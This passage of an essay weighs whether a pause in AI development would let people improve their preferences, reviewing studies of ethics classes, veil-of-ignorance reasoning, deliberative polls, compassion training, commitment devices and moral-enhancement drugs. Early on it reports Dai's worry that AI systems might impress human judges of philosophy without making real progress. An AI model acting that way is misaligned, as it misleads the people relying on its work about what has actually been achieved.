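| 10 years | 1 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 years | 4 | 1.0 | 27.0 |
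| 3 months | 1 | 9.4 | almost 0 |
| 3 months | 4 | 29.5 | almost 0 |

MacAskill's claim is false with even one slow problem but holds with even four fast ones, so the main disagreement is about how long the problems take. Dai compares the problems to questions about the nature of ethics and mathematics, which philosophers have argued over for much longer than a decade. He gives two other reasons why later years might matter more: a long pause could give people time to raise human intelligence, and humanity might make good decisions about AI only after its understanding passes some threshold.

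MacAskill hopes to solve the problems faster by putting AI systems to work on them. Dai has said that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But only humans can currently tell good philosophy from bad, and he fears that it will be easier for AI systems to impress human judges than to make real progress. If so, a short pause could end with people wrongly believing they had solved a problem. He also says his warning doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. A movement formed to solve these problems quickly would employ people whose jobs and reputations depended on appearing to succeed, and they might resist a longer pause when one was needed.

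Supporters of a pause also disagree about when it should begin. MacAskill favours pausing once AI reaches human level. Some supporters of waiting argue that AI could then help with safety research. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI policy, wants to pause as soon as possible. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), he accepts that an early pause would be hard to achieve but expects a later one to be harder. That seems likely, since AI systems that could do most jobs would be worth far more to the companies and governments that control them.

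Dickens made his case in July 2026. Later that month Dai asked for a delay until people had corrected their flaws, and set no end date. Development continued, and METR's November report on Anthropic described faster progress.

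## Trials of argument, teaching and group discussion

People who ask for more time to think assume that thinking improves people's preferences. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption without AI. They have taught students an argument and tracked what the students bought for lunch, asked people to judge a case as if they didn't know whom the decision would hurt, and brought hundreds of strangers together for a weekend of discussion. People's answers often change, but it is harder to tell whether the new answers are better.

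### Adjusting principles to cases

Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with moral judgements she is confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until they fit together. In the wide version, her principles and judgements must also fit what she believes about the world, including psychology and economics.

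Suppose Ana starts with the principle that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a pleasure one could do without. This explains why she thinks factory farming is wrong. Then she thinks of her neighbour, who took in a stray cat and feeds it factory-farmed chicken. The neighbour could do without the pleasure of owning a cat, so by this principle she is acting wrongly, but Ana is sure her neighbour has done nothing wrong. Ana could change her mind about the neighbour or drop the principle. Instead she adds an exception for keeping alive an animal that already depends on one's care.

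The new principle permits the stray but counts against paying a breeder for a kitten, since that brings another meat-eating animal into the world. Ana had no opinion about breeders before. If she agrees, she has worked out something new from values she already had. If she doesn't, she needs another round.

The method makes a person's moral beliefs coherent, but as with coherence in general, there can be more than one way to do this. Ana could also have ended the conflict by deciding that the suffering of chickens doesn't matter. People who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and the method provides no way to choose between them. Changing people's moral judgements may also leave their preferences unchanged. Ana already thinks her dinners are wrong and eats them anyway, so a good trial has to measure what people do as well as what they say.

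### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence that moral teaching changes behaviour comes from a study of 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*). For one week, about half the students studied an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage from factory farms. The other students did the same with an article and film about giving to charity.

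Two of the researchers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the students to buy less meat. Another, Eric Schwitzgebel, expected no measurable difference.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks. Before the lesson, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% for the students whose lesson was about meat and stayed at 52% for the others. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

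The trial wasn't strictly randomised, because the teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. The researchers also sent every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and of those who did, about 10% in each group bought something without meat. This part of the trial found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

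*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a repeat of the trial with 730 students, most of whom had teaching assistants who ate meat. All the students studied Rachels's article, and about half also saw the film in class. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of them, which they compared with receipts from 226 students outside the course. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among the students who had the lesson, and stayed at about 30% among the others. The fall was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

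The film made no detectable difference to opinions. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it. The film may have affected purchases more. The share of purchases that were meat fell from 30% to 21% with the film and from 30% to 25% without it, though the fall without the film only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

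It isn't clear how long such effects last. In the first trial the researchers saw no fading over at least several weeks, and the Covid pandemic prevented a year-long follow-up of the second. The researchers also describe a trial by three economists, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, in which students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their lunches and dinners with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But when the economists analysed three years of meals, they found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of a reversal.

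### What changed in the students

The comparison groups make it unlikely that the students were just wavering, as people did in the kidney study. It is less clear that Rachels's argument was what moved them. In the first trial, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13. Squaring that figure shows how much of the variation in purchases goes with the variation in opinion:

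$$(-0.13)^2 \approx 0.017$$

or less than 2%. In the second trial, some students said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month. Meat still made up 17% of their purchases, compared with 26% for everyone else.

Emotion and social pressure could explain some of the change. In the first trial, 59% of one teaching assistant's students agreed with Rachels's conclusion, compared with 27% of another's. In the second, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from almost none in some discussion groups to more than three-quarters in others. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

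For a student who already cared about animals and learned how farms treat them, buying less meat was probably an improvement by the information standard. The students were also free to ignore the lesson, and most kept buying some meat. But nobody asked them months later whether they were glad they had changed. The receipts can't show whether they had stopped wanting meat or still craved it and ordered something else, as Ana does on her better evenings.

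The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better, and because students face the choice several times a day. Arguments on other topics may work less well. In the first trial, students who read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were slightly less inclined to give them up than students who read about meat.

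Still, argument can affect giving. Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* describes an experiment in which about 335 people read each of five arguments for giving, and another 471 read a passage from a school science text. Average donations ranged from $3.32 to $3.98 after the arguments, compared with $2.58 after the science text. The researchers had picked these five arguments because they did best in an earlier round. Retesting them on more readers was a good way to rule out luck, but an argument can raise donations without being sound.

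The wider evidence on reducing meat consumption is also disputed. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis of the most rigorous randomised trials and concludes that no approach to reducing consumption of meat and animal products is well validated. People cut down on red and processed meat more easily, but if they switch to chicken, more animals may suffer. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the analysis handles missing data badly and leaves out small studies without good reason. The Riverside results are therefore evidence that teaching can change what people buy, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

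### Judging from behind a veil

Rawls also argued that fair rules are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they could not favour themselves because they would not know whether they were rich or poor, healthy or ill. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, turned this idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Participants first said what they would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Then they judged the same case without that assumption.

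In one experiment, a $200 donation could cure blindness in either two people in India or one person in the United States. Some American participants first imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020). They were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues describe this as a real donation decision, so the exercise affected more than answers to hypothetical cases.

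In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) applied the exercise to a hospital with one ventilator left during the Covid pandemic. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect these extra years of life:

$$\text{older patient first: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 15 = 7.5 \qquad \text{younger patient first: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 55 = 27.5$$

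In the larger of two trials, with 1,256 participants, 61% of those who had done the exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. Among people aged 60 or over, the figures were 62% and 33%. Among those aged 18 to 30, they were close, at 62% and 66%. The exercise removed the gap between the older and younger participants.

The result for older people comes from only 110 participants, after the researchers excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check. The figures were 55% and 33% when those people were included. The control group did no exercise at all, so extra thought or arithmetic may have contributed to the effect. An earlier experiment, about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians, used a better comparison. Some participants imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, and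 others a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The first group was more likely to approve of saving the pedestrians, although both groups did the same kind of calculation.

Most people would agree that their own age shouldn't affect their view of who deserves a ventilator. If the exercise removes that influence, it improves their judgement by a standard they already accept. But the participants gave their final judgement straight after the exercise, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts even a day.

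Some changes the exercise produces are less clearly improvements. In a well-known dilemma, pushing one man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. A person with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if someone pushed the man, and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. After the exercise, participants were more willing to approve of the push.

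Rawls would not have accepted this use of his veil. He thought that people behind it would not know the odds and would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. That rule also favours the younger patient, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65, but it gives no reason to push the man, since somebody dies either way. Approving of the push is also poor evidence of impartiality. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial in other ways, such as giving up something of their own to help strangers.

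### Deliberative polls

In a *deliberative poll*, people meet others whose position they would only imagine behind the veil. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method. A random sample of the public fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small groups with a moderator, and questions experts who disagree with each other. The participants then answer the questionnaire again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had good information and time to consider it, which is close to an idealised preference for a whole population.

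In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group only answered survey questions. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt more warmly about each other. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Fishkin's team has since held national polls on climate and energy in 2021 and on democratic reform in 2023.

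About a year after the 2019 event, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and his colleagues think the weekend made them more engaged in politics. A year is a long follow-up for this kind of research, though people can stay engaged while their views on particular policies drift back.

Deliberative polls do well on two tests of a claimed improvement. Participants are better informed, and they can resist influence because they answer in private and nobody asks them to reach agreement. The main risk is that the organisers decide which options participants consider when they write the briefing papers and the list of proposals. Even a balanced account of two positions may leave out a third. Some participants may also give more moderate answers because the event so obviously encourages moderation.

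### How discussion can make a group coherent

Discussion can also improve a group's preferences in a formal sense, even if its members never agree. Suppose three people have to decide how often a canteen will serve meat: every day, on some days, or never. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Every day | Some days | Never |
| Emil | Some days | Never | Every day |
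| Farid | Never | Every day | Some days |

Each person's ranking is perfectly consistent. But Dora and Farid prefer "every day" to "some days", Dora and Emil prefer "some days" to "never", and Emil and Farid prefer "never" to "every day". The group's majority preferences therefore go in a circle:

$$\text{every day} \succ \text{some days} \succ \text{never} \succ \text{every day}$$

The group's preferences form a cycle, like Carla's preferences about holidays. Any option the group picks will lose to another in a head-to-head vote, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

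The circle depends on Farid ranking the compromise last. Suppose he does so because he thinks a mixed menu would need two sets of pans, which the canteen can't afford. During the discussion he learns that the kitchen already has them. He still likes "never" best, but he now ranks "some days" second and "every day" last. Emil and Farid then prefer "some days" to "every day", and Dora and Emil prefer it to "never", so "some days" beats both alternatives and there is no longer a circle.

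The three still have different favourites, but they now agree that the question is how much meat to serve. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, one option then always beats every other in a two-way vote. It is the favourite of the middle voter when voters are ordered by how much meat they want. Against an option with more meat, she and everyone who wants less meat than she does will vote for her favourite, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning works against an option with less meat.

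Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) used data from deliberative polls to test whether real discussion has this effect. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the canteen example, that share rises from two-thirds to the whole group. In the polls, it rose after discussion, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best.

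A group that avoids circles is harder to manipulate through the order of votes, and it can say what it wants. But avoiding circles only shows that the group's preferences are coherent. Farid changed his ranking because he learned a fact about the kitchen. If the chair had announced that the only issue was the amount of meat, and Farid had gone along with it, the circle would also have disappeared. Ordering the options along a single line can also leave out something important. If the canteen couldn't afford two sets of pans, Farid's first ranking would have been wiser.

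### People who reason for a living

If moral reasoning reliably improved people's preferences, professional ethicists should be among the best examples. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* summarises a survey of American professors in which almost 60% of ethicists said eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they ate.

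The survey was one of a series by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust. They also looked at whether ethicists gave more to charity, donated blood, answered students' emails, kept in touch with their mothers, or stole fewer library books. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on any of a wide range of measures.

This is hard to reconcile with the classroom trials, in which a single lesson changed what students bought. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that ethicists may behave like their fellow academics whatever they believe, while students may leave a class thinking that their classmates' habits are changing. Or philosophy may have already changed the professors as much as it was going to when they were students. The comparisons also can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had chosen another subject. But they do show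 that many people who reason carefully about meat end up like Ana, with a judgement that has little effect on what they eat.

Ethicists' judgements may not be very stable either. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and the general public, and varied the order of the cases. One pair was the footbridge case and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley away from five people and onto one. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

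In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants wait and asked them to consider different versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented, and philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher who adjusts her principles to fit her judgements will end up with different principles if a different case comes first, and she may never notice. Ana might have reached another principle if she had thought about breeders before her neighbour's stray.

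These were quick answers to a questionnaire. A philosopher who works on a problem for years goes over the cases many times, in different orders, and colleagues point out what she misses. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting one person's judgement on one occasion than against trusting a long debate.

### Reasoning alone and reasoning with others

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments in conversation, according to a summary in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Their theory would explain why thinking alone does so little. In an argument, each person looks for reasons for her own view, and the others find the flaws in them. Someone who reasons alone also looks for reasons for her own view, but nobody objects, so she tends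 to become more confident of what she already thought.

On this theory, how a person reflects matters. In studies by Fernbach and colleagues (2013), people became less extreme in their views after having to explain step by step how a policy would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. People can notice when they fail to explain how a policy works, whereas they can nearly always think of another reason for their view. But later researchers repeated the experiment and did not find that explaining made people more moderate.

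Li and colleagues tested this more directly with 1,173 Americans, who discussed a public policy online in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes writing about their own view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others watched an unrelated video, and a third set reflected with the help of an AI system. Those who used the AI system had better discussions than the writers (by 0.27 standard deviations) and the video watchers (by 0.31), so writing alone did little more for the discussion than watching a video. The writers and the video watchers also changed their opinions mainly after talking to other people.

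Seven minutes is a short time, and a language model scored the discussions for qualities such as respect and well-supported arguments, so a higher score doesn't mean anyone reached a better view. Other evidence favours private thought. When the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied citizens' juries, they found that jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected on it than during the formal discussions.

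The two findings are consistent if reflection needs new material. Goodin and Niemeyer's jurors had been collecting information, whereas Li's writers had read only a short introduction to the policy and otherwise relied on what they already knew. If that is the explanation, a long pause in AI development would improve people's preferences most if they spent it learning new things and answering people who disagreed with them.

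## Trials of habit, meditation and drugs

New facts and good opponents can change what a person thinks, but Ana already thinks factory farming is wrong and still craves chicken. Another argument couldn't correct that craving. To lose it, she would have to work on the desire itself, and to resist it, she could set a penalty for giving in.

### Aristotle on practice

Aristotle thought that people train their wants through what they do. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compares acquiring character to learning a craft. People learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it, and they become fair or brave by doing fair or brave things, at first because a parent or teacher tells them to. He thought arguments persuade only people whose habits have prepared them, as a farmer prepares soil before sowing.

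Aristotle judges whether the training has worked by what the person enjoys. If Ana eats lentils but spends the meal wishing they were chicken, she has self-control but not what he calls temperance, which requires her to be content with the lentils. Her year of meatless canteen meals was this kind of training, except that she hadn't chosen it.

Practice can just as easily make people worse. Aristotle points out that people also become bad lyre players by playing the lyre, which is why they need a teacher. Like aspiration, habituation supplies no standard for which changes are improvements, so somebody has to choose the habits. Other people always choose for a young child, but an adult can choose her own, so Ana's second-order desire could guide her practice.

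A whole upbringing would be very hard to test in a controlled trial. The closest experiments are meditation trials, in which people practise a feeling or a way of paying attention every day for weeks.

### Does compassion training make people kinder?

The most informative of these experiments is the ReSource Project, a nine-month study that compared three kinds of mental training. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports its effects on 332 adults aged 20 to 55. One course trained attention to the body and the present moment, another cultivated gratitude, care and compassion, and a third taught people to observe their own thinking and take other people's points of view. Each three-month course began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly classes and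 about half an hour of practice a day. A comparison group took the tests without training.

The researchers measured generosity mostly through tasks in which participants could share money with a stranger, give part of €50 to charity, or use up their own keys in a computer maze to clear another player's path. Only the compassion course made people more generous, by 0.30 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. That would put a typical trained person ahead of about 62% of untrained people. Practice in taking other people's perspectives had no detectable effect on generosity, so understanding others better may not be enough to make people care more about them.

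Participants also described themselves as kinder after all three courses, by 0.27 to 0.40 standard deviations, so a researcher who relied on questionnaires would have concluded that every course had worked. But the changes people reported were almost uncorrelated with changes in their generosity (−0.02).

Most trials of meditation are shorter and less careful. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and combined the results of 16. Overall, they found a moderate rise in kind feelings and behaviour (a correlation of 0.26). Compassion and empathy rose, but aggression, prejudice and people's sense of connection with others did not reliably change. The reviewers rated 61% of the trials as weak and none as strong. In one trial, the researchers counted a result just short of statistical significance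 in meditation's favour, but dismissed an unfavourable result with the same p-value as not significant.

Kreplin and colleagues also found that compassion rose reliably only when the meditation teacher was an author of the study. An enthusiastic teacher may teach better, or participants may pick up on what the teacher hopes to hear. The effect was also reliable only in trials that compared meditators with people on a waiting list, not in those that gave the comparison group another activity, such as watching a nature video. But the average effect was almost identical in the two kinds of trial (0.36 and 0.37) and only the margin of error differed, so this is a less serious problem. More fundamentally, most of the compassion trials used a scale of self-compassion, which measures how kindly people treat themselves, and people could score much higher on it without becoming more helpful to others.

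Later reviews disagree about the size of the effect. *Others in Mind* (2023) combines 24 trials of mindfulness and finds an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. It also finds signs that unfavourable results went unpublished and warns that the effect may not last. *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* finds an effect of 0.43, but its reliable estimates are for single sessions after which researchers measured behaviour immediately. It finds no reliable effect on generosity.

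One recent trial followed participants for a year. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, assigned 34 classes (876 pupils) in four Chinese secondary schools to eight weeks of compassion training or relaxation. Both programmes had a weekly 45-minute class and 10 to 15 minutes of daily practice at home. Some of the compassion homework was close to what Aristotle recommended. For example, in one week pupils had to do something supportive for another person every day.

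By the end of the course, the compassion group's scores for moral development had risen 0.44 standard deviations more than the relaxation group's. A year later the advantage was 0.28. By then 40% of the pupils had dropped out, though the advantage remained when Sun assumed that those pupils had done worse than the rest. The scores came from the pupils' own answers, and the ReSource results give good reason not to treat such answers as evidence of behaviour. The compassion pupils had also discussed moral dilemmas in class, so they may have learned what a good answer looks like.

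### Binding oneself in advance

A person can also leave a desire as it is and make it harder to act on. A *commitment device* is an arrangement a person makes now to stop herself from later acting on a desire she doesn't endorse. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the morning, when she is resolved not to eat chicken, Ana could hand Ben $200 and tell him to give it to the meat industry if she eats any before the end of the month, so that she has a reason to resist in the evening.

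The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested such a device with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered them an account in which they could deposit their own money for six months, after which they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up. Even so, smokers who received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer made no difference to people who turned it down, the effect on those who accepted was

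$$\frac{0.03}{0.11} \approx 0.27$$

or about 27 percentage points, which is large for a habit that is so hard to break.

The difference was still there in a surprise test at twelve months, when the smokers no longer had any money at stake. Aristotle's idea that people form habits through practice could explain this, since the quitters had practised going without cigarettes for six months. A urine test can't show whether they had lost the craving or had only got better at resisting it.

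Commitment devices do well on the earlier questions about endorsement and freedom to refuse, because the person designs or accepts the penalty herself. But they work only for behaviour that someone can check, and fairness has no equivalent of a urine test. They also require a person who already wants to change her desires, so someone content with his bigotry has no reason to put down a deposit against it.

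### The argument that moral enhancement is urgent

Meditation courses and deposit contracts rely on volunteers. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity needs something more dependable. They begin by observing that great harm is much easier to do than great good. A driver can kill several people in a few seconds, but few people ever get the chance to save as many. Technology widens this gap. In the middle of the last century only a few governments could have destroyed civilisation, but in this one millions of people may be able to do so, for example with engineered diseases. Human sympathy evolved in small groups and still extends mainly to people close at hand.

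The danger grows quickly with the number of people who have such power. If $n$ people have it, and each has an independent chance $p$ of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

When $p$ is one in a million, this comes to one in 100,000 for ten people and 63% for a million people.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that we urgently need *moral enhancement*, which means making people more altruistic and fair, with drugs or genetic changes if those work. They think making people cleverer before making them better would add to the danger, because it would speed up the science that makes mass killing easier. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that speed up research. The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*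 that it would delay moral enhancement, which also depends on scientific progress.

The formula also shows how many people an enhancement would have to reach. If it made a random 900,000 of the million people harmless, the yearly risk would fall to about 10%, which is still intolerable. In practice, the people who refused it would not be random. If they included those most inclined to mass murder, the risk would hardly fall at all. Persson and Savulescu recognised this and argued that a safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, as schooling is.

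### What drugs have done so far

The best-studied candidate is citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In an early study, whose abstract Bownds (2010) reprints, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a different drug or a placebo, and asked them about moral dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to say that the harmful act was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to punish another player for an unfair offer in a game about dividing money. This was gentler, but it let more unfair offers go unpunished. The effects were strongest in people already high in empathy, whereas a treatment for dangerous people would need to work best in those with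 little empathy.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks were mildly painful and would go either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out.

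The researchers described each person's choices with a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of accepting $m$ more pounds and $s$ more shocks is

$$V = (1 - \kappa)\,m - \kappa\, s$$

A person with a $\kappa$ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person would be indifferent when $V$ is zero, which happens at a payment of $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ per shock. Volunteers on the placebo wanted an average of 44p for each shock to the stranger, and those on citalopram wanted 73p. Over the whole experiment, those on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger.

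The drug had nearly the same effect on the price volunteers put on their own pain, which rose from 35p to 60p a shock. So citalopram seems to have made them more averse to harm in general, without making them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. This agrees with other research on serotonin. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes serotonin as helping people and animals hold back when they expect something unpleasant, and notes that rats without it become insensitive to punishment.

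Holding back from harming someone is not always right. Harris and the bioethicist Sarah Chan ask whether Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats, would have done so if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence at the time came from imaginary dilemmas about harming the innocent, and that the other passengers were afraid and had no moral doubts about stopping the terrorist. The later shock experiment involved real harm, but it didn't test whether people on citalopram would use force to protect someone.

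Crockett and colleagues also gave 86 volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain. Like most people in these experiments, volunteers on the placebo wanted more money to shock the stranger than themselves. Among volunteers on levodopa, that difference mostly disappeared, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. So drugs can shift people's moral preferences in either direction.

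Such a shift isn't necessarily an improvement. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that if drugs count as moral enhancers because they make people behave in ways we like, then so do alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana. The citalopram trials also leave two of the earlier questions unanswered. Researchers measured the effect at its peak, a few hours after one dose, so the trials don't show whether it lasts. And because the volunteers didn't know whether they had taken the drug or a placebo, they couldn't notice its influence or say whether they endorsed it.

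### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection would apply even to a drug that worked. He quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that doing right is not a virtue if a person cannot do wrong. He thinks people are entitled to make the wrong choice, and he would rather rely on education and science to prevent disasters.

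Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who comes to care more about others is as free as someone who was kind to begin with. A kind man has no wish to kick his dog, and nobody thinks this makes him less free. The philosopher Thomas Douglas adds that enhancement could increase freedom. A man who believes in racial equality but feels an aversion to people of another race might be freer to act on his belief if a drug reduced the aversion. A drug that reduced Ana's craving for chicken might make her freer in the same way.

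The reply is convincing for drugs that people choose to take and can stop taking. If Harris's objection ruled those out, it would also seem to rule out a good upbringing, which makes some kinds of cruelty almost unthinkable. Compulsory treatment is harder to defend. A child can later argue with her parents and reject some of what they taught her, but someone on a compulsory drug would have no such say in what she becomes. Yet Persson and Savulescu's argument from catastrophe depends on compulsion, since the people the drug is meant for would not take it voluntarily.

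### Time, size and reach

The table sets these methods beside the lesson on eating meat. The effects are in different units, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | Time needed | Effect | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on eating meat | One class and some reading | Meat fell from 52% to 45% of purchases | At least several weeks | Large university classes |
| Compassion course for adults | Three months, half an hour a day | Generosity rose by 0.30 standard deviations | Measured when the course ended | Volunteers with time to spare |
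| Compassion classes in schools | Eight weeks | Pupils' own ratings rose by 0.44 standard deviations | 0.28 after a year | Whole classes |
| Deposit contract | Six months | 3 points more smokers quit among those offered it | Still present at 12 months | 11% accepted |
| Citalopram | One dose | Price of a stranger's shock rose from 44p to 73p | Measured only at its peak | Easy to supply, with no agreed moral use |

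None of these methods takes long, so people would have time for an eight-week course even if AI drove a century of technological progress in a decade. The larger difficulties are that the effects are small and most people don't take part.

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on life after automation, notes that 18.3% of American adults meditated in 2022, a figure that includes people who spend ten minutes with a phone app. If every one of them took the ReSource compassion course and gained as much as its participants did, the average for all American adults would rise by

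$$0.183 \times 0.30 \approx 0.055$$

standard deviations, which would be hard even to detect. The real figure would be lower, because few people would do half an hour a day for three months. *Spreading positive change*, a favourable review of meditation research, accepts that a nine-month course in person is unrealistic for many people.

Shorter app courses are more promising. In the trial described in *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. *Reducing Loneliness through the Power of Practicing Together* reports on ten-week app courses that took 12 minutes a day. People who practised with a partner kept up the practice better than those who meditated alone, probably because skipping a session would have let their partner down.

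Schools reach almost everyone of a given age, but large programmes have had disappointing results. Sun cites a trial of mindfulness in 84 British schools, with 8,376 participants, which found after a year that it worked no better than what the schools usually provided. The trial was about mental health, so it doesn't show whether compassion classes would make pupils kinder. Even if they did, today's twelve-year-olds won't be running governments or AI companies for decades.

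*What Will We Do?* argues more generally that forming people's interests takes generations, and that the adults whom machines will displace are "already formed". The ReSource results are some evidence against this, since participants averaging about 41 years old became more generous after three months of practice. But they had volunteered for a demanding course, and the change was small.

Within a few years, governments and employers could probably offer compassion courses and deposit contracts to millions of people. Those who accepted might become slightly more generous or give up a habit they already wanted to lose, but nothing in these trials suggests that a whole population's preferences would improve much in that time. Nobody has yet found a drug that reliably makes people care more about others, though such a drug could spread faster than any course.

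## AI as an aid to moral reflection

A compassion course reaches people who can spare half an hour a day, and a class on the ethics of meat reaches the students who enrol in it. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use an AI system every week, many of them for advice about their own lives. If such a system could help Ana work out what she wants and leave the decision to her, companies could offer the same help to nearly everyone within a few years, though a bad influence would spread just as quickly.

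### Designs for a moral assistant

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposals by how much of the judging they leave to people. At one extreme, an AI system decides what is right for its users. Its designers would have to pick a moral theory for it, although ethicists don't agree on one. Users would also defer to its moral judgement, so they might do the right thing more often without getting better at recognising it. At the other extreme, the system only helps people decide for themselves.

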